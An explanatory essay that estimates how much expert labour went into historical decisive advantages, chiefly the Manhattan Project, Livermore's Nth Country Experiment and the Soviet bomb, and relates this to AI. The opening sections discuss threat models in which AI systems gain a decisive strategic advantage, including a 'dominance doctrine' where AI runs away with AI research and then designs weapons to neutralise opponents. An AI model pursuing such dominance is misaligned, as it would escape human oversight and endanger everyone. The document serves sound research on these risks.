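# How much expert thinking lay behind history's decisive advantages, and what that suggests about AI

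## What is being estimated and how the labour is counted

A few wartime research programmes and military campaigns gave one side a very large advantage over its enemies. The best known is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Other common examples are Allied codebreaking in the same war and the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. All of them depended partly on cognitive labour, which is work that produces knowledge, designs, plans or decisions, rather than building, operating or fighting. Personnel records, operational histories and campaign accounts allow a rough estimate of how much of that labour each one took.

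Interest in such estimates comes largely from artificial intelligence. A developer that has trained an AI system can run many copies of it at once, and each copy uses a measurable amount of computation. If the great advantages of the past took only a modest amount of expert thinking, AI systems that think as well as experts might need only a modest amount of computation to produce another. The argument has weaknesses, since thinking may not have been the scarce input, and researchers disagree about how many human brains' worth of thinking a takeover would need. But the amount of thinking behind past advantages can be partly estimated from old records, and an error of a factor of a thousand in that estimate would change the conclusion.

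*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a closely related quantity as an open question. One of its roughly 400 questions is how intelligent a national AI project's systems would need to be to gain a decisive advantage over other countries. Barnett and Scher ask because a project that aimed at one specific capability could perhaps keep its systems less intelligent, and so run a smaller risk of losing control of them. They think the whole strategy is a bad one and favour an international halt. The historical record is evidence about something slightly different, how much work people of ordinary expert ability had to do. It is not obvious that a thousand competent chemists can stand in for one mind far better than any chemist, or that one such mind can stand in for them.

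The phrase "AI Manhattan Project" usually means something else, a state programme to build advanced AI. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) identifies such a programme by three features: the US government starts it, it pools private computing resources, and its spending on computation reaches a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at their peaks.

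### Two meanings of "decisive"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". On Bostrom's account, gaining this advantage depends on the gap between the best project and the next best, which grows when progress is fast and shrinks as ideas spread. In some of the historical examples he considered, the leader was only a few months to a few years ahead. Bostrom also distinguishes having the advantage from using it. A holder who used it could form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

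Military writers use "decisive" for much less, such as a battle or a weapon that settled a campaign or a war, whatever happened elsewhere in the world. In *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* (2002), a monograph for the US Army War College, the strategist Colin Gray divides decisive victory into operational, strategic and political levels. He argues that treating victory as all or nothing is a mistake, because a lesser "strategic success" or "strategic advantage" may serve a government's purposes well enough.

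The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 probably came closest to meeting Bostrom's standard, but whether it did is doubtful. In the discussion below Katja Grace's summary, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale recounts that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, and that Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths. Pimpale also proposes a stricter test, under which the holder must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing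 stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. The United States fails that test because it lacked the will, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The standard also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. So the historical cases are decisive in the weaker sense, and the estimates cover the thinking needed to settle one war or conquest. They are more likely too low than too high as estimates of the thinking needed to dominate everybody, though better tools could reduce the amount required.

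Even an accurate count of person-years would not measure an advantage, because an advantage is relative to what everyone else can do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Katja Grace's post, argues that new technologies normally spread, and that large groups then overtake the small group that started ahead. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. When a reader objected that a team need only outmatch the world's armies, he answered that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave it smaller than those armies. He considers such jumps conceivable but unlikely.

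People who expect AI to confer a decisive strategic advantage answer this in two steps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". In the first step, AI systems take over AI research, so a small lead keeps growing until nobody can catch up. In the second, the leader turns its systems to military research and develops weapons that neutralise its opponents cheaply. Past programmes offer no parallel to the runaway lead, but they are useful evidence on how a given amount of research leads to a weapon that changes the balance of power, which is the second step.

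### Counting people and counting work

A person-year is one person working full time for one year. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research and development, calls this a full-time equivalent and computes it by dividing the hours a person spent on research by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works. Someone who works full time in a laboratory for six months counts as 0.5, and a full-time employee who spends 30% of the year on research counts as 0.3. By convention, nobody can count for more than one in a year, so overtime in a wartime laboratory does not raise the total.

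An invented example shows why the choice of unit matters. A government runs a three-year programme to develop and build a new kind of radar. It has 200 full-time posts in the first year, 1,000 in the second and 600 in the third, and over the three years 1,400 people leave and are replaced. Peak employment, the largest number at work at one time, is 1,000. The number of people ever hired is 2,400: the 200 who started, the 800 who joined in the expansion and the 1,400 replacements. The work done is 200 + 1,000 + 600 = 1,800 person-years. A historian could quote any of these as the size of the programme. A historian who had only the peak figure might multiply it by three years and get 3,000 person-years, which is two thirds too many.

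Most of the 1,800 went on something other than thinking. Say that construction and plant operation took 1,200 person-years, clerical and other support work 240, and technicians 180. That leaves 180 expert person-years, an expert person-year being one by somebody doing research, design, analysis or strategy. This is the basic count. Other defensible rules move it a long way:

| What the count includes | Expert person-years |
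|---|---|
| Basic count | 180 |
| Basic count without the 60 spent on designs that the programme abandoned | 120 |
| Basic count plus technicians | 360 |
| Basic count plus 300 spent by two rival programmes that failed | 480 |
| Basic count plus 2,000 of earlier research that the design relied on | 2,180 |

Technicians are a borderline case. In the OECD's scheme they work under the direction of researchers, but their tasks include running experiments, making calculations and preparing computer programs, some of which is plainly cognitive labour. Old personnel lists may not separate them from scientists or craftsmen. In the radar example, that uncertainty alone accounts for a factor of two in the estimate.

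Whether to count failed lines of work depends on what the figure is for. Anyone repeating the radar programme with the finished design in hand could skip the abandoned designs, so 120 would be the right number. An AI project looking for a new advantage could not tell in advance which designs would fail and would have to work on those too, so its estimate should include the dead ends inside a programme. It is harder to decide whether to count rivals that failed. Their work added nothing to the winner's labour, but an estimate of the average labour needed for a success has to include it.

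Counting inherited knowledge (the science, tools and methods that a project received from earlier work) makes the largest difference in the table, and there is no natural point at which to stop counting. The US military once attempted something like a full account. For the Department of Defense's *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969), teams of specialists took twenty recent weapon systems and major pieces of equipment, picked out the science and technology that their predecessors had lacked, and traced each item back to "events", each a novel idea together with the work that tested it. They found 710, and the report acknowledges that a more exhaustive search would have found others. They counted only work done since the Second World War, which left out all earlier physics and chemistry. Within that period, basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, and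 some undirected research took twenty or more. Data collection ended in 1967, so the study covered little more than twenty years and was bound to miss some of the slowest contributions.

Money cannot always make up for missing knowledge. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, imagine the United States spending 4% or even 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, and conclude that it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody could yet divide the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes or shaping explosive lenses, that many engineers could work on at the same time. Projects therefore depend on inherited knowledge, which itself took labour to produce. There is still a good case for leaving that earlier labour out of a comparison with AI, because a system trained on the published literature inherits the same knowledge. The basic count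 then measures how much more thinking a project needed once the science was ready, so it cannot be used to estimate the thinking needed for an advantage whose science does not yet exist.

The person-year totals for the historical cases below were added up for this comparison from the records cited with each case. Unless otherwise stated, they include work on a project's own dead ends and exclude the earlier work it built on.

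### What a handful of cases can show

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate what to expect in a new one. A set of only a handful of cases, spread over several centuries, can give at most an order of magnitude, such as whether an advantage took hundreds of expert person-years or hundreds of thousands. Greater precision would be misleading even for spending, which is better recorded than labour. Levin and Maas put peak spending on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about 0.4% of American national income. Berg and Ho agree about the Manhattan Project but give about 0.8% for Apollo.

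A reference class also needs a rule for admitting cases, fixed before anyone looks at the answers. Levin and Maas show how easily a list can tilt. They want to know whether a huge engineering effort could one day deliver artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain. As the most comparable precedents they name the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider. Large-scale engineering brought all five to completion, and they see no compelling reason to expect AI to differ. But a list of completed projects could hardly have come out otherwise. The Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like general AI, appears only in a footnote, as an attempt made too early.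 (They add, fairly enough, that nine premature attempts would not make a tenth, successful one unimportant.)

The same problem is worse for famous military advantages, because they are famous for having worked. We can learn from them how much expert thinking went into successes, but to learn how often that much thinking succeeds, we also have to look at programmes that used as much expert labour and made little military difference.

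The outcomes also have to be comparable. Breaking an enemy's cipher, building a bomb and overthrowing an empire are different achievements, and an average of the labour behind them would describe none of them. It makes more sense to report each amount of labour alongside what it achieved. No one has ever achieved world domination in Bostrom's sense, so the available evidence consists entirely of smaller victories.

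## The Manhattan Project in its personnel and cost records

The Manhattan Project is a good case to start with because the US Army, which ran it, counted both the workers and the money. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 to build a bomb from either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, an artificial element. The District built factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium-235 and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. University groups at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia did much of the research that the factories depended on.

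### From people hired to person-years

Writers usually put the size of the project at about 125,000 people. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) traces that number to a once-secret volume in which the Manhattan District recorded its hiring. The project's contractors employed 125,310 people in June 1944, the peak month. By the end of 1946 they had hired about 610,000, a total Wellerstein read off a bar chart. He estimates that about 485,000 of them had joined by August 1945, when the bombs fell on Japan.

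The difference between 125,310 and 485,000 comes from turnover. In the spring of 1944, construction workers were leaving Hanford at 20% a month and Oak Ridge at 17%. Most resigned, often because they were ill or wanted to move elsewhere. The District blamed dust for a quarter of the illnesses at Hanford.

A replacement rate of 17% a month reconciles the figures. The District's monthly headcounts from April 1944 to August 1945 add up to 1.87 million person-months, and 17% of that is about 318,000 replacements. Adding the 125,000 people who first filled the posts gives 443,000. The remaining 42,000 of the 485,000 total would be replacements from before April 1944. The same rate adds about 129,000 hires between September 1945 and December 1946, for a total of roughly 614,000.

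Wellerstein chose the 17% rate because it fitted the total, so the fit isn't independent evidence for that rate. It is probably too high as a single rate for everybody, since Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, lost only 6.6% of its workers a month. Wellerstein also acknowledges that some hires may have been former workers returning.

The 1.87 million person-months equal 156,000 person-years, about 75,000 of them in construction and 81,000 in operation and research. But the District's monthly table begins in April 1944, when the workforce already exceeded 120,000, so the earlier build-up has to be estimated from other evidence.

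Spending can be used to estimate the labor before April 1944. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, a reader, Stan Norris, posted the District's monthly expenditure from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The District spent $1.21 billion between April 1944 and August 1945, or about $7,700 per person-year. At that rate, the $546 million spent earlier would have paid for about 70,000 person-years. The estimate is crude because the mix of wages, land and machinery changed as the plants went up.

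Strike records allow a check that does not use cost data. The Manhattan District calculated that 374,867 hours of construction work had been lost to stoppages by the end of 1946, a tenth of 1% of the potential total. So construction took about 375 million hours. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, ordered a 54-hour week at Hanford, or about 2,700 hours a year. At that pace, 375 million hours is 139,000 person-years. The monthly table accounts for 83,000 of them after March 1944, which leaves 56,000 for the earlier period. The researchers and plant operators already at work in that period add perhaps 10,000 more.

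If construction workers left at 18% a month and everyone else at 6.6%, Wellerstein's 485,000 hires imply a similar total, about 60,000 person-years before April 1944. The flat 17% rate implies only 20,000, which is hard to believe for a workforce that reached 120,000 by the end of that period.

| Period and evidence | Person-years |
|---|---|
| April 1944 to August 1945, monthly headcounts | 156,000 |
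| Before April 1944, from spending | 70,000 |
| Before April 1944, from construction hours | 66,000 |
| Before April 1944, from hiring and turnover | 60,000 |
| Whole project to August 1945 | 216,000 to 226,000 |

About 220,000 person-years is a reasonable central estimate. Multiplying peak employment by the three years of the wartime project would give 376,000. The true total is probably somewhat above 220,000, because the table covers contractors' employees and may leave out many of the District's soldiers. It also leaves out workers at ordinary firms that sold the project pipe, pumps and steel.

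### How much of it was expert work

Los Alamos is the easiest part to estimate. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official chronicle, reports that the working population at Los Alamos doubled about every nine months and reached 2,231 in May 1945. If that growth was steady, the laboratory had about 325 people when it opened in April 1943, 650 in January 1944 and 1,100 in August 1944. This amounts to about 2,060 person-years of work up to May 1945. The summer of 1945 adds nearly 600, for a total of about 2,650.

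The May 1945 staff comprised 1,109 civilians, 1,055 soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment and 67 others. The army had created the detachment for enlisted men with technical training. In Hawkins and colleagues' breakdown by occupation, scientists, from junior scientist upwards, predominated among the civilians, and technicians, draftsmen and scientific assistants among the soldiers. Of the soldiers, 29% had college degrees. If half the civilians and all the soldiers with degrees did expert work, the experts numbered about 860, or 39% of the staff.

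The payroll gives some support to a number of that size. In June 1945 the laboratory paid about $175,000 in monthly salaries, excluding machinists and other shop workers, who were by then paid hourly. If the average salary was $300 a month, about 580 civilians were on salary, some of them clerks.

A degree is a poor test of who did expert thinking, though. *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025) describes the first few hundred soldiers of the detachment as mostly mechanical, electrical or chemical engineers, many of whom worked directly with the scientists. Others were machinists and electronics technicians. Counting technicians as well as scientists might raise the expert share to three quarters, so Los Alamos used roughly 1,000 to 2,000 expert person-years. Only a small part of that was theoretical physics. In the last year of the war, more than half of the staff worked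 in the machine shops and the weapon physics, explosives and ordnance divisions.

The staff of the other research groups are harder to count. The Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, a guide to who worked where, names the leaders and sections of the Chicago laboratory, which Arthur Compton set up in January 1942, but does not give staff numbers. It also shows how freely people moved between laboratories. Samuel Allison directed the Chicago laboratory until November 1944, and Hawkins and colleagues report that he arrived at Los Alamos that month, so adding up the laboratories' staff lists would count him twice.

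Spending is again the best guide to the amount of labor that went into research outside Los Alamos. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published a breakdown of the project's costs to the end of 1945. It lists $69.7 million for research and development outside Los Alamos and $26.9 million for Clinton Laboratories, the pilot plant for plutonium at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos cost $74.1 million for what was probably about 3,400 person-years by the end of 1945, or about $22,000 per person-year. Research there was expensive because the army had to build a town on a remote mesa and then a test site in the desert. The university groups already had buildings and libraries, so their cost per person-year may have been closer to the $7,700 average for the whole project. At those two rates, the combined $96.6 million paid for between 4,400 and 12,500 person-years. If the expert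 shares were the same as at Los Alamos, that included between 1,700 and 9,000 expert person-years.

The number of engineers who designed the plants and made them work has to be estimated, because the District's monthly tables separate construction from operation and research but don't break the figures down further. If 2% of the roughly 205,000 person-years outside the laboratories went to design and process engineering, that is about 4,000 person-years, and if 10% did, it is about 20,000. Both percentages are assumptions. The lower one, equivalent to one engineer for every fifty workers, might be enough for a familiar kind of factory, but the companies at Oak Ridge and Hanford were building kinds of plants nobody had built before, and often had to start construction before the research was finished.

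| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Other research laboratories | 1,700 | 9,000 |
| Design and process engineering at the plants | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Total expert person-years | about 7,000 | about 30,000 |

Uncertainty about plant engineers accounts for two thirds of the gap between the totals. Most of the rest comes from the cost of a research worker and how technicians are counted. Expert work made up between about 3% and 14% of the 220,000 person-years.

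Both totals include the project's dead ends, some of which were large. The staff at Los Alamos originally organised their work around a gun that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another. In the summer of 1944 they found that plutonium from a reactor gave off too many stray neutrons for this method, because its atoms sometimes split on their own. The gun still worked for uranium, but for plutonium the laboratory had to turn to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. Hawkins and colleagues describe how the laboratory created two new divisions for this work. A small group also worked throughout on a hydrogen bomb that nobody expected to use in that war. The project spent another $26.8 million on heavy-water plants as a reserve in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors.

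The totals leave out earlier research, including British calculations that the Americans used. In the summer of 1942, nine physicists met at Berkeley to review the theory of the bomb. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the physicists already had enough information to leave no large gaps in their understanding. They also concluded that a bomb would take a major scientific and technical effort. Nearly all of the 7,000 to 30,000 expert person-years came after that meeting, when the basic physics was largely known. Three young physicists later showed that designing a bomb can take far less expert time once people know that one works.

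### Why 4% is too low a share for thinking

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) uses the same cost breakdown to correct the popular view that the bomb was a feat of pure science. Roughly 80% of the $1.89 billion spent to the end of 1945 went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. Oak Ridge received 63% of the total, Hanford 21%, Los Alamos 4%, and other research and development 4%. Most of the rest paid for raw materials and overheads.

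Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, but that figure leaves out research done elsewhere. Adding the other research and the pilot plant at Oak Ridge raises the share to about 9%, which falls within the range of 3% to 14% for expert person-years. This supports the range only loosely, because money and labour measure different things. Half of the Los Alamos budget went on buildings and equipment, and in June 1945 its warehouse was handling 54 tons of goods a day.

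The larger omission is the expert work done at the plants. The project's patent office examined technical reports and notebooks, and by the start of 1947 had registered 5,600 inventions in 493 subject classes, covering every stage from the mined ore to the finished bomb. Wellerstein argues that the physics was the easiest part for other countries to work out themselves. The hard parts were the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering, and the official account published in 1945 left them out for that reason.

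The Manhattan District's records of where it sent its experts fit this view. By the time of Hiroshima, the District had individually selected more than 3,600 soldiers with scientific or technical skills. Los Alamos had 1,055 of them in May 1945, so most must have gone elsewhere. Du Pont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, moved many of its best technical people there from its other businesses, and Tennessee Eastman did the same at Oak Ridge with staff from Kodak plants. When the operating plants ran short of engineers in 1944, the navy lent the District up to 145 officers trained in engineering, chemistry or physics.

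Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein makes a similar point about Germany, whose physicists understood a good deal of the science but never came close to an industrial programme. Thinking may also have mattered in the factories, but even 30,000 expert person-years would have produced no weapon without the other 190,000, most of which went into building and running the plants.

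### Why the payoff was so large

The bomb's effect was out of proportion to the labour that went into it, mostly because of physics. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares explosives in its case study *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* by the amount of TNT needed to match one kilogram of each. By this measure, the first nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

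The calculation assumes that explosives had been improving by a constant percentage each year since gunpowder. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. That is more than eleven doublings, so a jump of 7,000 years implies that each doubling had previously taken about 600 years. The figure is so large partly because explosives had improved so slowly before. When AI Impacts assumed growth by a fixed amount each year instead, the jump still came to more than 3,000 years.

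The picture changes when the measure is explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts compares costs for each ton of TNT or its equivalent, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of producing one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, with a share of the whole project's cost | $111,000 |

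AI Impacts finds no clear sign that nuclear weapons were at first a cheaper source of explosive energy than conventional explosives, but the evidence is thin. The figure for the cost of one more nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot guessed $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the filling of a conventional bomb, not the casing and fuse.

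Power per kilogram mattered more because somebody had to carry the bomb to the target. The Nagasaki bomb was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. A B-29, the largest American bomber of the war, could carry about ten tons, so delivering the same energy with ordinary explosives would have taken some 2,000 flights. (The comparison flatters the atomic bomb a little, since many small explosions do more damage than one large one of the same total energy.)

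Grace attributes the jump to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy. Splitting a nucleus releases vastly more energy than rearranging the electrons in a molecule, and no kind of explosive falls in between. She rejects the common explanation that the chain reaction made the difference, because older explosives also depended on them. She also warns against treating the bomb as evidence that AI will advance just as abruptly, because she sees no obvious equivalent of that energy gap in AI.

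The same caution applies to the amount of thinking. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew by 1942 that an enormous store of energy was there to be released. The same number of expert person-years spent on improving TNT would have achieved very little. The figure of 7,000 to 30,000 person-years therefore measures the work needed to exploit one exceptional discovery, and is weak evidence of how common such discoveries are.

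### Whether the advantage was decisive

Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready, so the project could decide only the war with Japan. Japan's leaders opened surrender negotiations on 10 August, four days after Hiroshima and one day after Nagasaki. But the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria within hours, which ended Japanese hopes that Moscow would help to negotiate a peace. The bombings and the Soviet invasion came so close together that we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more.

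Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet invasion did more to make Japan surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the invasion had the greater effect on Japan's leaders. Sadao Asada gave more weight to the bomb, arguing that it let ministers who wanted peace overcome the army's resistance without blaming the army for the defeat. The emperor's statements support both views. He mentioned a new and cruel bomb in his broadcast of 15 August, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet invasion and not the bomb. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered by November 1945 without either. Later historians have doubted that the survey's interviews with Japanese officials support so firm a conclusion.

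In all of these accounts, Japan was already losing. The bomb may have ended the war months earlier and spared both sides an invasion, but it probably did not determine who won.

The American monopoly that followed, which lasted until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, was a better test of whether the bomb allowed one country to dominate others. During those four years the Soviet government installed communist regimes across much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift. Its monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it did not let the United States control Soviet actions.

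One reply is that the monopoly could have been decisive if the United States had had more bombs and been willing to use them. The stockpile was small. Brookings counts four devices made by August 1945, three of which had already been exploded. AI Impacts cites a second-hand count of nine made by the end of the Bikini tests in the summer of 1946, with four left. The army had also modified only 46 B-29s for the atomic programme by September 1945.

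The supply of nuclear material, rather than design work, limited the number of bombs. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the first bomb for use against Japan was ready within four days after the last of its uranium arrived, and the crews had spent most of the time since the July test waiting for more material. After the war the government let production capacity shrink. Employment by the District's contractors fell from 88,393 in August 1945 to 36,950 in October 1946, and annual spending fell from $939 million in 1944 to $281 million in 1946. Wellerstein attributes the decline to post-war uncertainty and delay in Congress. So the small stockpile, like the refusal to fight a preventive war, resulted partly from American choices.

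This is a good explanation of why the monopoly achieved so little, but it does not prove that a larger stockpile would have brought dominance. By May 1949, three months before the monopoly ended, the United States had many more bombs. That month, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

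## An experiment and a repetition: designing a bomb once it was known to be possible

The scientists of the Manhattan Project did not know until July 1945 that an atomic bomb would explode. Everyone who has tried to build one since then has known from the start that it was possible, and has also known a good deal about how the first bombs worked. Two later efforts give some idea of how much that knowledge helped. The Soviet Union built a bomb, and in the 1960s three young Americans designed one on paper.

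### Three physicists and a library

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about the next, which they called the Nth country. President Kennedy had warned a year earlier that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Managers at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment from May 1964 to April 1967. They wanted to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources (Frank 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, coordinated the technical side.

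The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and held one-year posts there. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, the three could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing help, but they had to take care to avoid secret information because they worked in a weapons laboratory. Their goal was to design a weapon that would give a small country noticeably more influence in foreign affairs, even if the country built only a few.

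A committee of senior staff stood in for the workshops and test sites of a real programme. When the designers wanted an experiment or certain kinds of calculation, they wrote a request, and the committee wrote back with a result. Frank allowed only written messages because a raised eyebrow could give an answer away.

By the designers' own record, the project took about three person-years, including half a person-year spent writing the report. Up to December 1965, Dobson spent a quarter of his time on it and Pipkorn half, and Selden worked full time for the last six months of that period, which comes to about 1.6 person-years. In 1966 Selden worked full time and Dobson half time, which adds 1.5.

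The work could have taken less than those three years. At first the physicists worked separately and duplicated each other's efforts, and they spent a lot of time wording their requests. They also chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb that Los Alamos had produced, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They believed they could have finished the other much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, objected that a government would probably care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

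In other respects the figure of three is too low, because it omits the hours of the committee and of the people who ran the computers. The three physicists were also better than average. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

### Whether the design would have worked

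The experiment ended with a "hypothetical test", after which Dobson and Selden toured government agencies giving secret briefings. Nobody told them how the design had fared until after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank then said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein thinks people have read too much into this. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (Wellerstein, 2012), he points out that government censors removed nearly everything in the report that bears on whether the design would work. In the surviving parts of their review, Eby and Germain note that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with two of the designers' numbers, and they call confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". Wellerstein found no sign in the report that anyone but the designers expected the bomb to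 perform as planned. His self-described hunch is that it would have produced a few kilotons at most.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 are some evidence against his view. In his introduction to the briefings, Frank said two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the designers had used only open sources, and the experiment was a success. A State Department notice for one briefing called the result a "workable" design. But Frank had helped to run the experiment, and a bomb could "succeed" in his sense even if it exploded with much less power than predicted. The laboratory judged the design credible, but nobody without a security clearance can check that judgement.

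The dispute matters less for estimating labour than for arms control. Even if the design needed a thorough revision and the whole job took ten times the effort, the total would be 30 person-years, still far below the figure for Los Alamos.

Wellerstein's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the three physicists only designed a bomb and never had to obtain the nuclear material, shape the parts or assemble the device. By the estimate in Frank's report, a small country that wanted to build one would spend about $60 million on plants to supply the material and about $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people. A single year of operation would therefore take roughly a hundred times as much labour as the design had.

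### Where the difference from Los Alamos came from

Los Alamos used 1,000 to 2,000 expert person-years, or between 300 and 700 times as many as the three physicists at Livermore. Much of that ratio reflects a difference in the task. Much of the work at Los Alamos, such as machining parts and testing explosives, had no counterpart at Livermore, and some of it went on a weapon that the laboratory abandoned. If a tenth of its expert work corresponded to what the Livermore physicists did, the fair comparison is 100 to 200 person-years against three, or against six if the committee and computer staff put in as much time as the designers. The ratio is then somewhere between 15 and 70. (The tenth is a guess.)

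The rest of the gap has several causes, one of which is that the later team knew a bomb was possible. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Groves telling an inquiry in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off, and that the world's scientists learned more from this than they could have from anything else. Dobson and his colleagues also knew which approaches had succeeded, so they could choose one early without keeping another in reserve.

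By 1964 they could also draw on two decades of published research on shock waves, explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, much of it for peaceful purposes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes Dobson's remark that such information "greatly reduces the amount of preliminary experimentation you'd have to do". People at Los Alamos had often had to make the measurements themselves. Livermore also had electronic computers, while the wartime laboratory had relied on desk calculators and punched-card machines.

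No one knows how much each advantage contributed, because the laboratory ran the experiment once, with a single team that had all of them. The designers declined to compare their technical progress with that of Los Alamos, but they noted that the wartime staff had its own advantages, including more people, more experience and some of the best physicists in the world.

### The Soviet Union repeats the whole job

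The Soviet project had to produce the factories as well as the design. It was small until Hiroshima. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that it involved about 1,000 people, or perhaps fewer, in early 1945. Stalin made it a crash programme on 20 August of that year. Holloway gives official figures for 1951, which add up to more than 600,000 people:

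| Work | People involved |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Uranium prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar work | about 100,000 |

The Soviet figure isn't comparable with the roughly 610,000 people whom the Manhattan Project's contractors hired in total, because it appears to count people involved at the time, as peak employment does. It also dates from two years after the first test, when the programme was still growing. Half of the people were finding or mining uranium, whereas the Manhattan Project could use ore that had already arrived from the Belgian Congo. Without them, about 300,000 remain, more than twice the American peak of 125,310. Poor equipment explains some of the excess. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet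 Atomic Bomb*, reports that builders at one enrichment plant did all their work by hand until construction machinery began to arrive in 1947. We can't tell from these figures exactly how much labour the first Soviet bomb took, but nothing in them suggests that knowing a bomb was possible made the industrial work small.

Soviet scientists knew much more than the fact that a bomb was possible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy. According to several accounts that Shamberg cites, using the American design saved a year. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that the spies' help as a whole saved about two years. Wellerstein (2015), replying to readers of *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can say how much time was saved, because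 the Soviet scientists redid all the work independently.

The Soviet team had good reasons to redo the work. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, feared that the documents might be a trap, and confirming that the design was authentic took many experiments and calculations. He also could not tell most of his staff where his information came from. Many assumed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

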